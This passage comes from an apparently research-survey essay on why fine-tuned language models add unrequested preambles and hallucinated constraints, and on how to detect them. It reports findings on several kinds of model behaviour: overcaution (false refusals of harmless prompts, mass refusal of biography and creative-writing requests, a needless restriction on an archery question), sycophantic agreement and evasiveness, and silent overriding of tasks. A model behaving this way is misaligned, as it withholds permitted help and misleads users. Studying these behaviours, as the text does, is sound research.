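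A model trained to imitate answers can learn to mention source material it was never given. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) uses the same model as teacher and student. The teacher receives a prompt together with a worked example or a passage of text, while the student receives only the prompt and learns to match the teacher's probabilities. The teacher sometimes began its answers with phrases such as "Based on the text..." or "Following the example...", and the student sometimes wrote these phrases too, although it had no text or example.

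Such an opening is an unrequested preamble that also refers to material the user never supplied. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss suppressed the phrases without lowering accuracy, but the paper calls this a heuristic fix and doesn't report how often the phrases appeared. Unlike in ordinary SFT, the student learns from its own attempts rather than from a fixed set of answers. Even so, this is the most direct example here of hidden context producing a false assumption about the prompt.

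A teacher model's knowledge can also be hidden context. Another paper called *PRISM*, unrelated to the one on recovering instructions, tests a fine-tuning method on a cleaned version of LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real conversations. In the cleaned version, answers from DeepSeek-V3 replace the original ones. DeepSeek-V3 is much larger than most models trained on such data. If it states a fact that a smaller model doesn't know, nothing in the prompt helps the smaller model predict it.

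Instructions that a model writes for existing answers create a further gap. *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation* (2024) describes the standard method. Researchers train a model to write an instruction for a given answer, run it on texts from the web, and pair each text with the resulting instruction. A second model scores the pairs from 1 to 5, and only those with the top score go into the training set. This filtering was critical to the gains.

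Whoever wrote a web page knew who would read it and why, but a back-translated instruction may mention neither. For example, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) instructs a model to write a "concise, generic user question" that the text would answer. An article about winter hiking for families with small children might get the question "What should I pack for a winter hike?" A model trained on that pair would learn to recommend a child carrier to people who had not mentioned children. The prompt's scoring scale gives lower scores for irrelevant information, which would catch the worst mismatches, but a text can seem relevant to a question and still depend on a condition that the question leaves out.

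Annotator guidelines and lost earlier turns should have the same effect, though none of these studies documents a case. A company might tell its writers to recommend a doctor in every answer about health, or to assume the reader is in the United States, and then publish the answers without these rules. Similarly, if a user says in their first message that they are vegetarian and asks for a recipe in their third, a training pair made from the third message alone would match a general request with a vegetarian recipe.

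### Evidence from unfamiliar facts

The best experiments on this kind of imitation concern knowledge. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied what a model learns from questions whose answers it does not know. They propose that it can still lower its loss by learning a "blind guess", the single distribution of answers that fits all the unfamiliar examples best:

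$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \in \text{unfamiliar}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i)$$

Here $s_i$ is the training answer to question $i$. In SFT, the best guess is the mix of answers in those examples. This is the same mixture as in the hidden-context argument when the question does not help the model choose among the answers.

To test this, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark. They counted a question as unfamiliar if the base model gave the correct answer a low probability. In one training set, the correct answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In a second, the answers to familiar questions were spread evenly, but the answers to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. On new questions, both models favoured the correct letter when the subject was familiar. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions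 approached an even spread, while the second model's approached half B and half C.

They then used TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions. When the training answer to every unfamiliar question was "I don't know", the model gave that reply more often as new questions became less familiar. When the same number of "I don't know" answers were assigned to random questions instead, familiarity did not affect how often the model gave that reply. In the first case, the model had learned when to say "I don't know", and not only how often, but this required a pattern it could detect.

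In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on longer answers. Their method, Recall Rewrite, breaks each training answer into separate claims and asks the base model five questions about each claim that needs knowledge, with two attempts per question. It treats a claim as known if at least two questions get a supporting answer and at most two get a contradicting one. Another model then rewrites the training answer without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little remains.

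The researchers used 3,468 prompts from Open Assistant, a volunteer-written dataset. With Qwen3 4B as the base model, 79.4% of the claims that needed knowledge counted as known. Training on the rewritten answers raised the share of correct claims from 36.0% to 56.2% in biographies, and from 76.6% to 84.2% on the WildHalu benchmark, which covers a wider range of subjects. But the model refused to write 252 of the 500 biographies, compared with 4 after standard training, and the number of correct claims fell by about half.

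In a more controlled test, Becker and colleagues varied only the share of known claims. Every training set had the same prompts, 1,777 ordinary answers and 302 refusals.

| Known claims in the training answers | Correct claims, WildHalu | Correct claims, biographies | Biographies refused, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 84.7% | 51.8% | 214 |
| 50% | 78.7% | 39.5% | 13 |
| 0% | 79.0% | 39.1% | 4 |

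Removing all the unknown claims improved accuracy, but a model trained on data in which half the claims were known did no better than one trained on data with no known claims. One possible reason is that refusals form a consistent pattern only if no other training answer goes beyond the model's knowledge, which would fit the result with "I don't know". Answers in the 100% set also contained more claims than those in the 0% set (16.5 versus 12.6).

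The repair had a side effect that resembles an added condition. The model trained with Recall Rewrite refused 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, and most of those 30 asked for creative writing. Stories rarely depend on obscure facts, so the caution learned in training was unnecessary for these prompts.

### How one answer affects similar prompts

The mixture formula describes the end of training for one kind of prompt. It does not explain how a condition spreads to prompts outside the training set. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, analyses how a training step on one example changes a model's predictions for another. To a first approximation, the change is a product of three factors:

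$$\Delta \log p(\cdot \mid x_o) \approx -\eta\, \mathcal{A}(x_o)\, \mathcal{K}(x_o, x_u)\, \mathcal{G}(x_u, y_u)$$

Here $x_u$ and $y_u$ are the training prompt and answer, $x_o$ is another prompt, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The prediction gap $\mathcal{G}$ is the difference between the model's probabilities and the training answer, so an answer the model gave a low probability has a larger effect. The similarity $\mathcal{K}$ measures how similarly the model treats the two prompts. The normalisation $\mathcal{A}$ turns changes in the model's raw scores into changes in log probabilities.

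Suppose a training answer recommends the bus from Lisbon to Porto because the writer knew that the traveller was a student. Before this training step, the model gives "choose the cheapest option" a probability of 10% for both this prompt and a question about getting from London to Paris. In a simple model with one yes-or-no choice, a learning rate of 1 and a similarity of 0.8 between the two prompts, one training step on the Lisbon prompt raises the log-odds for the London prompt by $1 \times 0.8 \times (1 - 0.1) = 0.72$, which raises the probability from 10% to about 19%. For a prompt with a similarity of only 0.1, the probability rises to less than 11%. These numbers are invented and the learning rate is unrealistically high, but many small steps can add up to a similar change.

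The formula also suggests why a condition does less harm when the prompt states it. If the Lisbon prompt had mentioned a student with little money, the bus would have been an expected answer, so the gap and the push on other prompts would both have been smaller.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, measured how similarity affects factual accuracy. They trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 facts that it already knew and 8,000 that it did not, then tested it on other known facts. Its accuracy on these peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned the new facts. When the training set contained only known facts, accuracy stayed high.

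To find the cause, the researchers taught the model invented facts that assigned places to countries. Some places had names that resembled real ones, such as "Bergadena", a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". With a million new facts, training on the realistic names lowered accuracy on known facts by 39 points, while training on the codes lowered it by no more than 4. With 10,000 new facts and four degrees of resemblance to real names, accuracy fell by 2.1, 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points, from the least realistic names to the most.

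This result fits the learning-dynamics account but is hard to explain by imitation alone. If models hallucinated only because training rewards them for answering beyond their knowledge, the codes should have done as much damage as the names. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that interference between similar facts is the main cause. Kang and colleagues, however, studied questions that the model could not answer in the first place. Imitation could explain the guesses on those unfamiliar questions, while interference explains the loss of known facts.

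Kaplan and colleagues also reduced the damage without changing the data. They froze a copy of the model after one round of training on known facts, then continued training with a penalty for moving away from the copy's output probabilities. This form of self-distillation cut the loss of accuracy from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. On 15,000 examples from the Alpaca instruction dataset, the drop from the peak shrank from 7.4 points to 1.7.

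It is unclear whether the same penalty would prevent added conditions. It preserves the behaviour of the frozen copy, so it could help if the copy does not already add them. But if the copy was trained on answers with hidden context, the penalty would preserve the tendency to add conditions.

### Repairing the training data

If hidden context causes a model to add conditions, the simplest fix is to put that context back into the prompt. For back-translated instructions, developers can also test whether each instruction contains enough information to produce its answer.

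Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *HSS-Synth*, built such a test into a pipeline for the humanities and social sciences. A model reads a web document and writes an instruction that states the field, genre, length, main points, structure and narrative voice. A model then answers the instruction without the document, and the pipeline compares the answer with the original. It keeps the pair only if the core content agrees and the instruction covers the essential information.

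Adding this check raised the fine-tuned Qwen3 8B model's average score across eight groups of abilities from 51.26 to 55.22. About 60% of the gain came from tasks with long inputs, where the score rose from 28.37 to 47.24. The score for instruction following stayed at 38.67. The improvement does not show that the model added fewer conditions, although the check should in principle remove pairs with hidden context.

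The last step of the pipeline may even restore some hidden context. A model sees the original document while writing improved answers, but the training pair contains only the instruction and the new answer. Peng and colleagues tell the model to prioritize the instruction if it conflicts with the document, but a detail from the document can still enter an answer without any conflict. The average score rose again, to 57.84, so general scores can improve even when a step could let more hidden context into the data.

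Another method finds the constraints that an existing answer meets and adds them to its prompt. *Constraint Back-translation Improves Complex Instruction Following of Large Language Models* (2024) calculates some of them with simple programs, including the answer's length, the number of words per sentence and the three most important keywords. *Suri* (2024) has GPT-4 Turbo write a main goal and about ten constraints for each long text. *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026) also uses a model to find constraints that the answer meets but the query does not state.

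In the earlier example, this would add "in at most 50 words" to the 300 prompts with short answers and remove the mixture. The program can do this from the length of the answer, without the writer's real instructions. Conditions such as "for a reader with little money" are harder to recover from the answer alone. A program can also add a constraint the writer never had, such as "exactly three sentences" when the writer just happened to use three. This is harmless in itself, but if every prompt in a dataset has a long list of constraints, the model gets little practice with prompts that have none.

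*RECAST* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) starts the same way but then replaces the answers. It extracts constraints from existing prompt-answer pairs, selects a compatible set, writes it into the prompt, and has several models answer the new prompt. The resulting dataset has 30,000 examples and 19 types of constraint. On the paper's own benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 30.54 after training on this dataset and 26.96 after training on the original one. At the hardest level, the share of answers that met every constraint rose from 2.0% to 4.5%, while at the easiest level it fell slightly, from 19.5% to 18.5%.

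The same base model scored much worse after training on two datasets that keep the original answers: 13.79 with the constraint back-translation dataset and 0.88 with Suri. It scored 18.83 after training on ordinary ShareGPT conversations. So adding constraints to training prompts does not guarantee that a model follows them, though Suri's texts are also very long and may suit the benchmark poorly. RECAST's new answers could also bring back hidden context, since the models that write them may add their own conditions. The benchmark would not detect this because it measures only whether a model obeys stated constraints.

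Developers can also cut unneeded material from the answers. In *Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) turned 123,786 low-scoring examples into 54,888 new ones. In the final stage, a model checks whether each answer addresses its question directly and marks unnecessary, irrelevant or redundant text for revision.

Compared with merging the examples in a single step, the whole reconstruction process raised the average score of Mistral 7B from 45.6 to 52.2 and that of Llama 3.1 8B from 51.9 to 57.4. The process also combined sources and repaired incomplete questions, so it is unknown how much cutting text contributed. The experiment by Ghosh and colleagues with shortened LIMA answers gives clearer evidence that cleaner examples lead to less surplus text. Neither study tested whether such cuts also remove silent constraints,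 or only the words that reveal them.

### The experiment that would test the argument

A direct test would keep the training answers the same and change only whether the prompts state the condition those answers meet. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) ran a test close to this in *Inoculation Prompting*. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on short mathematics questions, with every answer in Spanish and in capital letters. The prompts did not ask for Spanish or capitals, but the model learned to use both, even on unrelated requests.

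They then repeated the training with the same questions and answers but added a system message, "You always speak in Spanish." When they tested this model without the message, it still often used capitals but answered in English, since the training prompts had already accounted for the Spanish. When they trained with a message about capital letters instead, the model wrote in Spanish and hardly used capitals.

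In another version, which resembles the mixture in the 50-word example, half of the training answers were in Spanish and half in French, and nothing in the prompts explained the difference. On new requests, the model answered in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%, close to the even split in the data. When only the Spanish half had a system message, the model reliably answered in French.

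Tan and colleagues also tested whether any added message would work, using a dataset of insecure code that makes models trained on it behave badly on unrelated questions. Messages that described the unwanted behaviour greatly reduced it. A similarly worded message that did not describe the behaviour had no such effect. They suggest that a suitable message makes the answers less surprising and so weakens the pressure to change the model in general. This matches the role of the prediction gap in Ren's formula.

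These results are the strongest support here for the hidden-context argument, but a change of language is not a typical hallucinated constraint because it is obvious in every sentence, whereas an assumed budget or reader's level may affect only one choice in an answer. The unstated traits also appeared in all or half of the training answers, while a given condition might appear in only a few per cent of the answers in a real dataset.

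A closer test could use recipe requests, with 30% of the training answers written for vegetarians. Four models would start from the same base model and differ only in their training data.

| Training set | Prompts | Answers | Predicted result on new requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden condition | No mention of diet | 30% written for vegetarians | Vegetarian recipes clearly more common than in the control |
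| Stated condition | "I am vegetarian" in the prompts for those 30% | The same | About as many as in the control |
| Misplaced condition | "I am vegetarian" in a random 30% of prompts | The same | About as many as with the hidden condition |
| Control | No mention of diet | None written for vegetarians | The ordinary rate of vegetarian recipes |

The control matters because some ordinary recipes contain no meat. If one in ten is meatless, the mixture argument predicts that $0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 37\%$ of the answers from the model with the hidden condition will be vegetarian recipes. With 1,000 new requests and one sampled answer to each, the standard error would be about 1.5 percentage points, small enough to distinguish 37% from 10%. The misplaced condition shows whether any mention of diet in the training prompts is enough or the mention has to match the answers.

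The recipes should use only dishes and ingredients that the base model knows, so that unfamiliar facts do not affect the result. The researchers should also repeat the test with the condition in 1%, 5% and 10% of the answers, and with a less obvious condition, such as a small kitchen or a limited budget. If the hidden and stated versions produced equally many vegetarian recipes, the model would be copying the answers regardless of the prompts, and stating the constraints in the prompts would not fix the data. If both stayed near the control, this amount of fine-tuning would be too weak to teach the condition.

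## Causes other than supervised fine-tuning

Tan and colleagues showed that SFT can teach a model a trait that its training prompts never mention. But a released assistant's preambles and added constraints may have other causes. Preference training, safety rules, vague prompts and long reasoning can each produce them, and several may affect the same answer.

### Preference training

Preference training could produce preambles and caveats if the people or models that compare answers favour them. A reward model gives each answer $R$ to a question $Q$ a score $r(Q, R)$. Developers usually fit the scores so that the probability of a judge preferring $R_1$ to $R_2$ is

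$$P(R_1 \succ R_2 \mid Q) = \sigma\big(r(Q, R_1) - r(Q, R_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Preference training can turn judges' mild preference for friendly openings into a fixed habit in the model. Suppose a friendly opening adds 0.4 to the score, so that judges choose the friendlier of two otherwise equal answers about 60% of the time. A model trained to imitate the chosen answers would use the opening in about 60% of its own. A model trained to maximize the score would be pushed toward using it every time, although developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the starting model.

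People tend to favour longer answers. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 29,347 answers from 21 models, which 1,396 people rated from 1 to 100 in late 2023. Among answers to the same prompt, an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher. The same increase in refusals or remarks about being an AI was associated with a rating 2.14 points lower, and cautious phrases made almost no difference (0.05). The median answer had only 57 words, so this preference may not extend to much longer answers.

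*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) searched seven preference datasets for features that distinguish the two answers in a pair. It then estimated how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being chosen when both answers are the same length. The table shows some of the results.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
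| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Gives direct advice instead of asking clarifying questions | +7 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Community Alignment | Says the answer depends on the person's preferences and circumstances | +1 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainable options | −34 |

These results are evidence against the idea that people reward hedging. They also suggest one way hallucinated constraints could arise, because a model that learns to advise without asking has to guess whatever the user left out. However, the last row is evidence against this explanation, since annotators penalised answers that stressed a value the user may not have raised.

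Reward models also penalise expressions of doubt. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before an answer. When the correct answer had this hedge, the models' accuracy at picking it fell by an average of 22.6%. All five also tended to prefer a wrong answer without the hedge to a wrong answer with it.

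An older reward model scored correct solutions higher when the researchers padded them from about 171 words to 477, while several newer ones scored them lower. Developers had trained the newer models on data meant to remove the preference for longer answers, and seem to have overcorrected. Corrections during preference training can also overshoot. One correction in *BA-DPO* (2026) removed 77% to 89% of the length that training had added, but left the model favouring the shorter answer.

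The evidence on warm openings is mixed. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time. Their example of a flattering answer begins "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" Judge models picked the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people picked it about half the time. Reward models picked it about as often as people did.

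*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports almost no correlation (−0.007) between markers of politeness and being the chosen answer. An example in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) shows a penalty for filler, with "Rome" scoring higher than "It is Rome" when the question is what the capital of Italy is. Warmth is therefore most likely to enter through preference data labelled by judge models.

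Researchers can separate the effects of preference training from those of SFT by using the same answers for both. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, using OLMo 3 7B, whose developers publish its training data and checkpoints. When the user objected to a correct answer, the model abandoned it 12% of the time after SFT and 32% of the time after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of each chosen answer relative to the rejected one. When the researchers instead continued SFT on the chosen answers alone, the rate rose by less than half as much.

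The contrast between the chosen and rejected answers mattered more than the chosen answers themselves. In about half of the pairs, Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen answer and Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected one. The larger model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. DPO on these pairs alone produced a model that gave in at a rate of 35%, and swapping the labels reduced the rate to 0.6%. The data contained no clear examples of giving in, so the trained model must have picked up the tendency from ordinary answers.

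The same design would work for preambles. Preference training would be the cause if preambles became more common under DPO and less common under DPO with the labels swapped, while SFT on the chosen answers changed their frequency little.

### Safety training and written policies

A safety policy sets out which requests a model should refuse and when it should add a warning. Developers can put these rules into example answers, preference pairs or a system message, so a policy may act through SFT. Even so, warnings caused by a policy should be distinguishable, because they should cluster on harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as the archery question that GPT-5.2 Instant answered with a restriction, and should change when the policy does.

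Training on safety examples can change how a model responds to harmless requests. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) describes models that learned to refuse harmful requests in Hausa. After SFT on gold-standard examples, the model wrongly refused 40.5% of harmless prompts. After DPO it refused only 11.0% of them and still refused every harmful one. Here SFT made the model too cautious, and preference training corrected most of the problem. The study measured refusals, but not how often the model gave a warning before a full answer.

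Retraining a model without the safety examples would show how many warnings depend on them. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) reports such a run for a related fault, in which a model silently overrides the task. Without safety data, SFT still raised the paper's measure of this fault by 8.7 percentage points, and DPO raised it by another 11.5, so the fault did not require safety examples. If a similar run removed the warnings on harmless prompts but left the greetings, safety data would explain only the warnings.

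A developer could also directly test the effect of a written policy by changing one rule, such as when to warn about weapons, and keeping the rest of the training the same. If the policy is in a system message, the developer only needs to run the same model without the message.

### Vague prompts

A model has to guess at details missing from the prompt, however its developers trained it. This may explain many everyday cases of added conditions, such as an assumed budget or level of knowledge. It cannot explain why models invented edges in the graph-colouring puzzles, because those prompts listed every edge.

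Many of the guesses models make about unstated requirements are useful. Yang and colleagues found in *What Prompts Don't Say* that at least one combination of model and prompt reliably met 65% of the requirements without being told. The reasoning model o3-mini did so in 44.7% of cases, slightly above the average for the three models. Leaving a requirement out of the prompt lowered the rate at which models met it by an average of 22.6%, and by up to 93.1%. The study did not count unwanted conditions, so it doesn't measure how often guesses do harm.

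The guesses were also unstable. The success rate varied from prompt to prompt more than twice as much for unstated requirements as for stated ones. The August version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May 2024 version to write skimmable text without being asked to. The prompts were the same, so the difference must come from the model. A model has to guess when the prompt leaves a requirement out, and its training influences what it guesses.

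*The One-Word Census* (2026) compares open checkpoints' answers to 96 prompts with those of 105 other models. Base models already ranked the most common answer first among the usual candidates in 56% to 68% of cases, against 17% by chance. SFT did not raise this share, but in the largest model it concentrated more probability on the common answer. Many default answers therefore seem to come from pretraining, and SFT makes the model give them more consistently.

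SFT can also create a default answer. One word became a model's most common answer only after SFT, when it made up 14% of answers. Its share then fell to 7% after DPO and 2% after reinforcement learning. The word appeared in 395 of the 2.15 million SFT examples.

To tell whether a model added a condition out of learned habit or because it had to guess a missing detail, researchers can supply the detail and see whether the condition disappears. They can also give the incomplete prompt to both the base model and the SFT model. If the two supply different details, fine-tuning has changed the guess. Stating every requirement in the prompt could prevent such guesses, but Yang and colleagues found that accuracy on stated requirements dropped by up to 19% as prompts listed more of them.

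### Long reasoning

Heyman and Zylberberg suggest that reasoning models may invent edges because they confuse their own earlier reasoning with the prompt, but they did not test this. A model processes both as one sequence of tokens, so it might write "suppose 6 and 7 are joined" while exploring a puzzle and later treat this as part of the puzzle. The models still had access to the list of edges throughout, because the prompts and answers were short enough. As a remedy, they propose marking every token as either prompt or reasoning, much as models already encode each token's position.

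Their results only partly fit this idea. If longer reasoning meant more confusion, errors should become more common at higher reasoning effort, but they became much rarer for both o3-mini and Grok. This does not rule the idea out, because a longer chain of thought also gives a model more chances to correct itself. Confusion alone also does not explain why models most often invent the edge between the last two vertices, which Heyman and Zylberberg suggest comes from a weakness in how models represent numbers or order. GPT-4 invented edges too, although it was not a reasoning model.

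Reinforcement learning may also make a model worse at using information in the prompt. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) measures how well models recall items from their context. When a version of OLMo 3 7B learned to code through reinforcement learning, its recall in one of the harder settings fell from 59% to 51% over 2,400 steps. For OLMo 2 7B, however, failures fell from 194 in 400 for the base model to 58 after SFT, 49 after DPO and 48 after reinforcement learning.

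A separate probe could still recover the items from that model's internal activity with no clear decline, which suggests that the model kept the information but used it less. This failure to recall stated items is different from inventing new ones.

Reinforcement learning can also produce a stock opening. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), a model trained this way usually begins "Alright, I have this problem". Forcing the base model to start with "Alright" recovered a substantial part of the improvement from reinforcement learning. The phrase seems to trigger useful reasoning, even though it looks like an unrequested preamble.

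Researchers could test for this confusion by inserting a false edge, as a supposition, into a half-finished chain of thought and checking whether the model later treats the edge as given. Running the test before and after reinforcement learning would show whether that stage makes the confusion worse. If a model adds the same condition when it answers without reasoning text, the condition must have another cause.

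### Comparing every checkpoint

The cleanest available test uses a fully open model, whose developers publish the weights after each stage of training. Researchers would give the same prompts to the base model and to the checkpoints after SFT, preference training and reinforcement learning. They would use simple factual questions to check for preambles and puzzles that state every rule to check for hallucinated constraints. If either behaviour became more common after a particular stage, they would look for its cause there first.

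In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind on sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. They gave 3,027 requests for advice to the checkpoints of three open models. GPT-4o judged whether each answer validated the user's feelings ("validation") and whether it avoided direct guidance ("indirectness"). The table omits answers that were incoherent or didn't address the user's situation, including more than half of the base models' answers.

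| Model | Measure | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | Validation | 47.1% | 84.1% | 89.3% | 88.4% |
| OLMo 3 7B | Indirectness | 58.8% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 89.5% |
| Tülu 3 8B | Validation | 43.9% | 64.8% | 60.6% | 60.1% |
| Tülu 3 8B | Indirectness | 45.5% | 90.5% | 94.3% | 93.6% |
| SmolLM3 3B | Validation | 36.9% | 80.9% | 75.6% | 74.2% |
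| SmolLM3 3B | Indirectness | 36.9% | 87.6% | 87.1% | 87.7% |

Both measures rose sharply between the base model and the SFT checkpoint and changed little afterwards. SmolLM3's indirectness had already reached 79.7% after an additional stage of reasoning training before SFT, so SFT does not account for the whole rise in that model.

Preference training had a larger effect on responses to 2,000 posts by people whom an online forum had judged to be in the wrong. DPO raised the indirectness of these responses from 65.4% to 83.8% in OLMo 3 and from 69.6% to 82.7% in Tülu 3. It seems to make models more evasive when a direct answer would tell users they are at fault.

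The result also depends on how researchers measure a behaviour. Blank and colleagues found that OLMo 3 gave in to objections far more often after DPO. Yang and colleagues used different questions and more elaborate objections, some with invented citations, and the rate hardly changed (from 60.5% after SFT to 63.8% after DPO). For Tülu 3, both teams found that the rate fell.

*Emergent Unfaithfulness* measures behaviour closer to silent constraints. On safety-related prompts, one of its categories of unfaithful behaviour rose from 6.2% after SFT to 46.9% after DPO in Tülu 3 70B, while hedging rose only from 2.3% to 4.9%. This increase may not all reflect added constraints, because a model can also override a task by dropping a condition. None of these checkpoint studies reports a rate for unrequested preambles or hallucinated constraints, so their evidence on both is indirect.

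A habit that raters rewarded in one assistant can reach another through the example answers in its SFT data, so even a clear rise at SFT would not prove that imitation was the original source. Other models wrote much of the SFT data for these open models, and Yang and colleagues point out that those models had themselves been through preference training. Each new stage also changes both the data and the training objective, so researchers need controlled runs, such as SFT and DPO on the same answers, to separate their effects.

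Open models may also lack some of the habits of commercial ones. *Not X, but When* (2026) measures a stock construction in Mandarin that commercial models used 2.38 to 8.68 times per 10,000 characters. The rate was at most 1.41 in twelve open checkpoints, and below 0.5 in ten of them. Only companies with the intermediate checkpoints of commercial models can find out at which training stage such a habit appeared.

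## How to detect and strip preambles automatically

Preambles are easier to detect than hallucinated constraints because they always come at the start of the output. The detectors that use the least compute compare that text with a list of known phrases, and those that use the most run every answer through another language model. A detector that also deletes text can remove part of the answer, or the only words that show what the model assumed.

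| Method | Input | Output | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| String rules | The text of the answer | A shortened answer | Deleting content that looks like a stock opening |
| Strict and loose scoring | Answers to prompts with checkable instructions | Two accuracy scores | Counting differences that have nothing to do with preambles |
| First-token classifier | The model's probabilities for its first token | A predicted type of reply | Missing a preamble that comes before a real answer |
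| Comparison with the base model | Both models' probabilities for the opening | A score for each opening | Flagging openings that the answer needs |
| Judge model | The prompt and the answer | A label for each answer | Missing an unknown number of preambles |

### String rules

A string rule searches for fixed patterns of characters. For example, a rule might find any answer that begins with "Sure", "Certainly" or "Here" and delete everything up to the first colon or line break.

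| Answer | After the rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Sure! Here is the poem: Roses are red…" | "Roses are red…" | Correct |
| "Certainly not: petrol can ruin a diesel engine." | "petrol can ruin a diesel engine." | Deletes the reply to a yes-or-no question |
| "Here are three hotels under €100: …" | The list of hotels | Hides a price limit that the user never set |
| "Sure, it is Paris." | Unchanged | Misses the preamble |
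| "¡Claro! Aquí tienes el poema: …" | Unchanged | Misses a preamble in Spanish |

The hotel error is the worst of these. The rule removes the text that states the constraint, so the user can no longer see why the model recommends only cheap hotels. A broader rule would cause new errors. For example, if it deleted the whole first sentence after "Sure", it would delete the answer in "Sure, it is Paris".

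Developers use rules to strip preambles from text that models write as training data. In *Rephrasing the Web* (2024), a model paraphrases web pages and sometimes begins with "Here's a paraphrase". The clean-up program looks for a colon or paragraph break in the first sentence and cuts the unwanted opening before it. If flagged words remain, the program discards the text.

If very little text remains after stripping, the output may have contained little except a preamble or a refusal. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *AI Brown and AI Koditex*, had 13 models continue English and Czech texts. Chat models often began with phrases such as "Certainly! Here is a continuation in a similar style:", which the researchers removed. They excluded a sample from the clean version of their collection if the remaining text was shorter than a minimum length set in advance for each language.

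Each language needs its own list of phrases. In the translation study by Briakou and colleagues, Mistral Large declined to translate a web address into Ukrainian and explained in Ukrainian that the segment was a link. A list of English openings would not catch that explanation. Choosing the list by the language the user asked for isn't enough, because several models in the Czech experiment sometimes wrote in English or mixed the two languages.

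### Strict and loose scores in IFEval

Some benchmarks allow for stock openings in their scoring. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, introduced IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words or a ban on commas. The strict score checks each answer as the model wrote it. The loose score counts an instruction $i$ as followed if at least one of eight versions of the answer $r$ follows it:

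$$\text{followed}_{\text{loose}}(r, i) = \operatorname{Any}_{t=1,\dots,8}\ \text{followed}\left(T_t(r), i\right)$$

The eight versions $T_t(r)$ are all the combinations of three changes, including the answer with no change at all:

- Remove the asterisks that mark bold or italic type in Markdown, a simple formatting language.
- Remove the first line, to skip an opening such as "Sure, here it is:".
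- Remove the last line, to skip an ending such as "Hope it helps."

The table shows the scores of the two models that Zhou and colleagues tested in 2023.

| Model | Measure | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Prompts with every instruction followed | 76.89% | 79.30% |
| GPT-4 | Single instructions followed | 83.57% | 85.37% |
| PaLM 2 S | Prompts with every instruction followed | 43.07% | 46.95% |
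| PaLM 2 S | Single instructions followed | 55.76% | 59.11% |

Under loose scoring, GPT-4 passes 13 more of the 541 prompts and PaLM 2 S passes 21 more, but these are not counts of preambles. The gain can also come from removing asterisks, a closing line or real content. For example, if the limit is 100 words and the answer has 110, deleting a 15-word first line makes the answer pass even though the model broke the instruction. Zhou and colleagues warn about such false positives and use the loose score only to complement the strict one.

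The gap also undercounts preambles, because most openings break no instruction. For example, "Sure, here it is:" breaks a ban on commas but not a 400-word minimum. If the preamble and the answer are on the same line, deleting that line removes both.

To find preambles with IFEval, a researcher could apply only the change that removes a response's first line, and only to instructions that almost any preamble would break, such as the one to put the entire output in JSON. Responses that fail before the line is removed and pass afterward probably contain preambles, and are few enough to read by hand.

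### Detection from the first token

A program can also look at the model's probabilities before the model has written anything. Kainan and Zychlinski (2025), in *Do Stop Me Now*, use them to recognise stock replies after a single step, so that a company can stop generating the reply or pass the chat to a smaller model. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Give the model a chat and record the logarithm of its probability for every possible first token.
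2. Compare this list of numbers with the lists from chats whose type is already known.
3. Find the three most similar chats and choose the most common type among them.

Their dataset has about 3,000 chats of four types: harmful requests that a model should refuse, messages of thanks, greetings, and ordinary conversation. They repeatedly held back a fifth of the chats for testing. Accuracy was between 99.4% and 99.8% for five open models. Two of these were reasoning models, for which the researchers inserted an empty reasoning section before the answer. Accuracy was 97.9% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 97.4% for GPT-4o, whose interfaces both show only the 20 most probable tokens.

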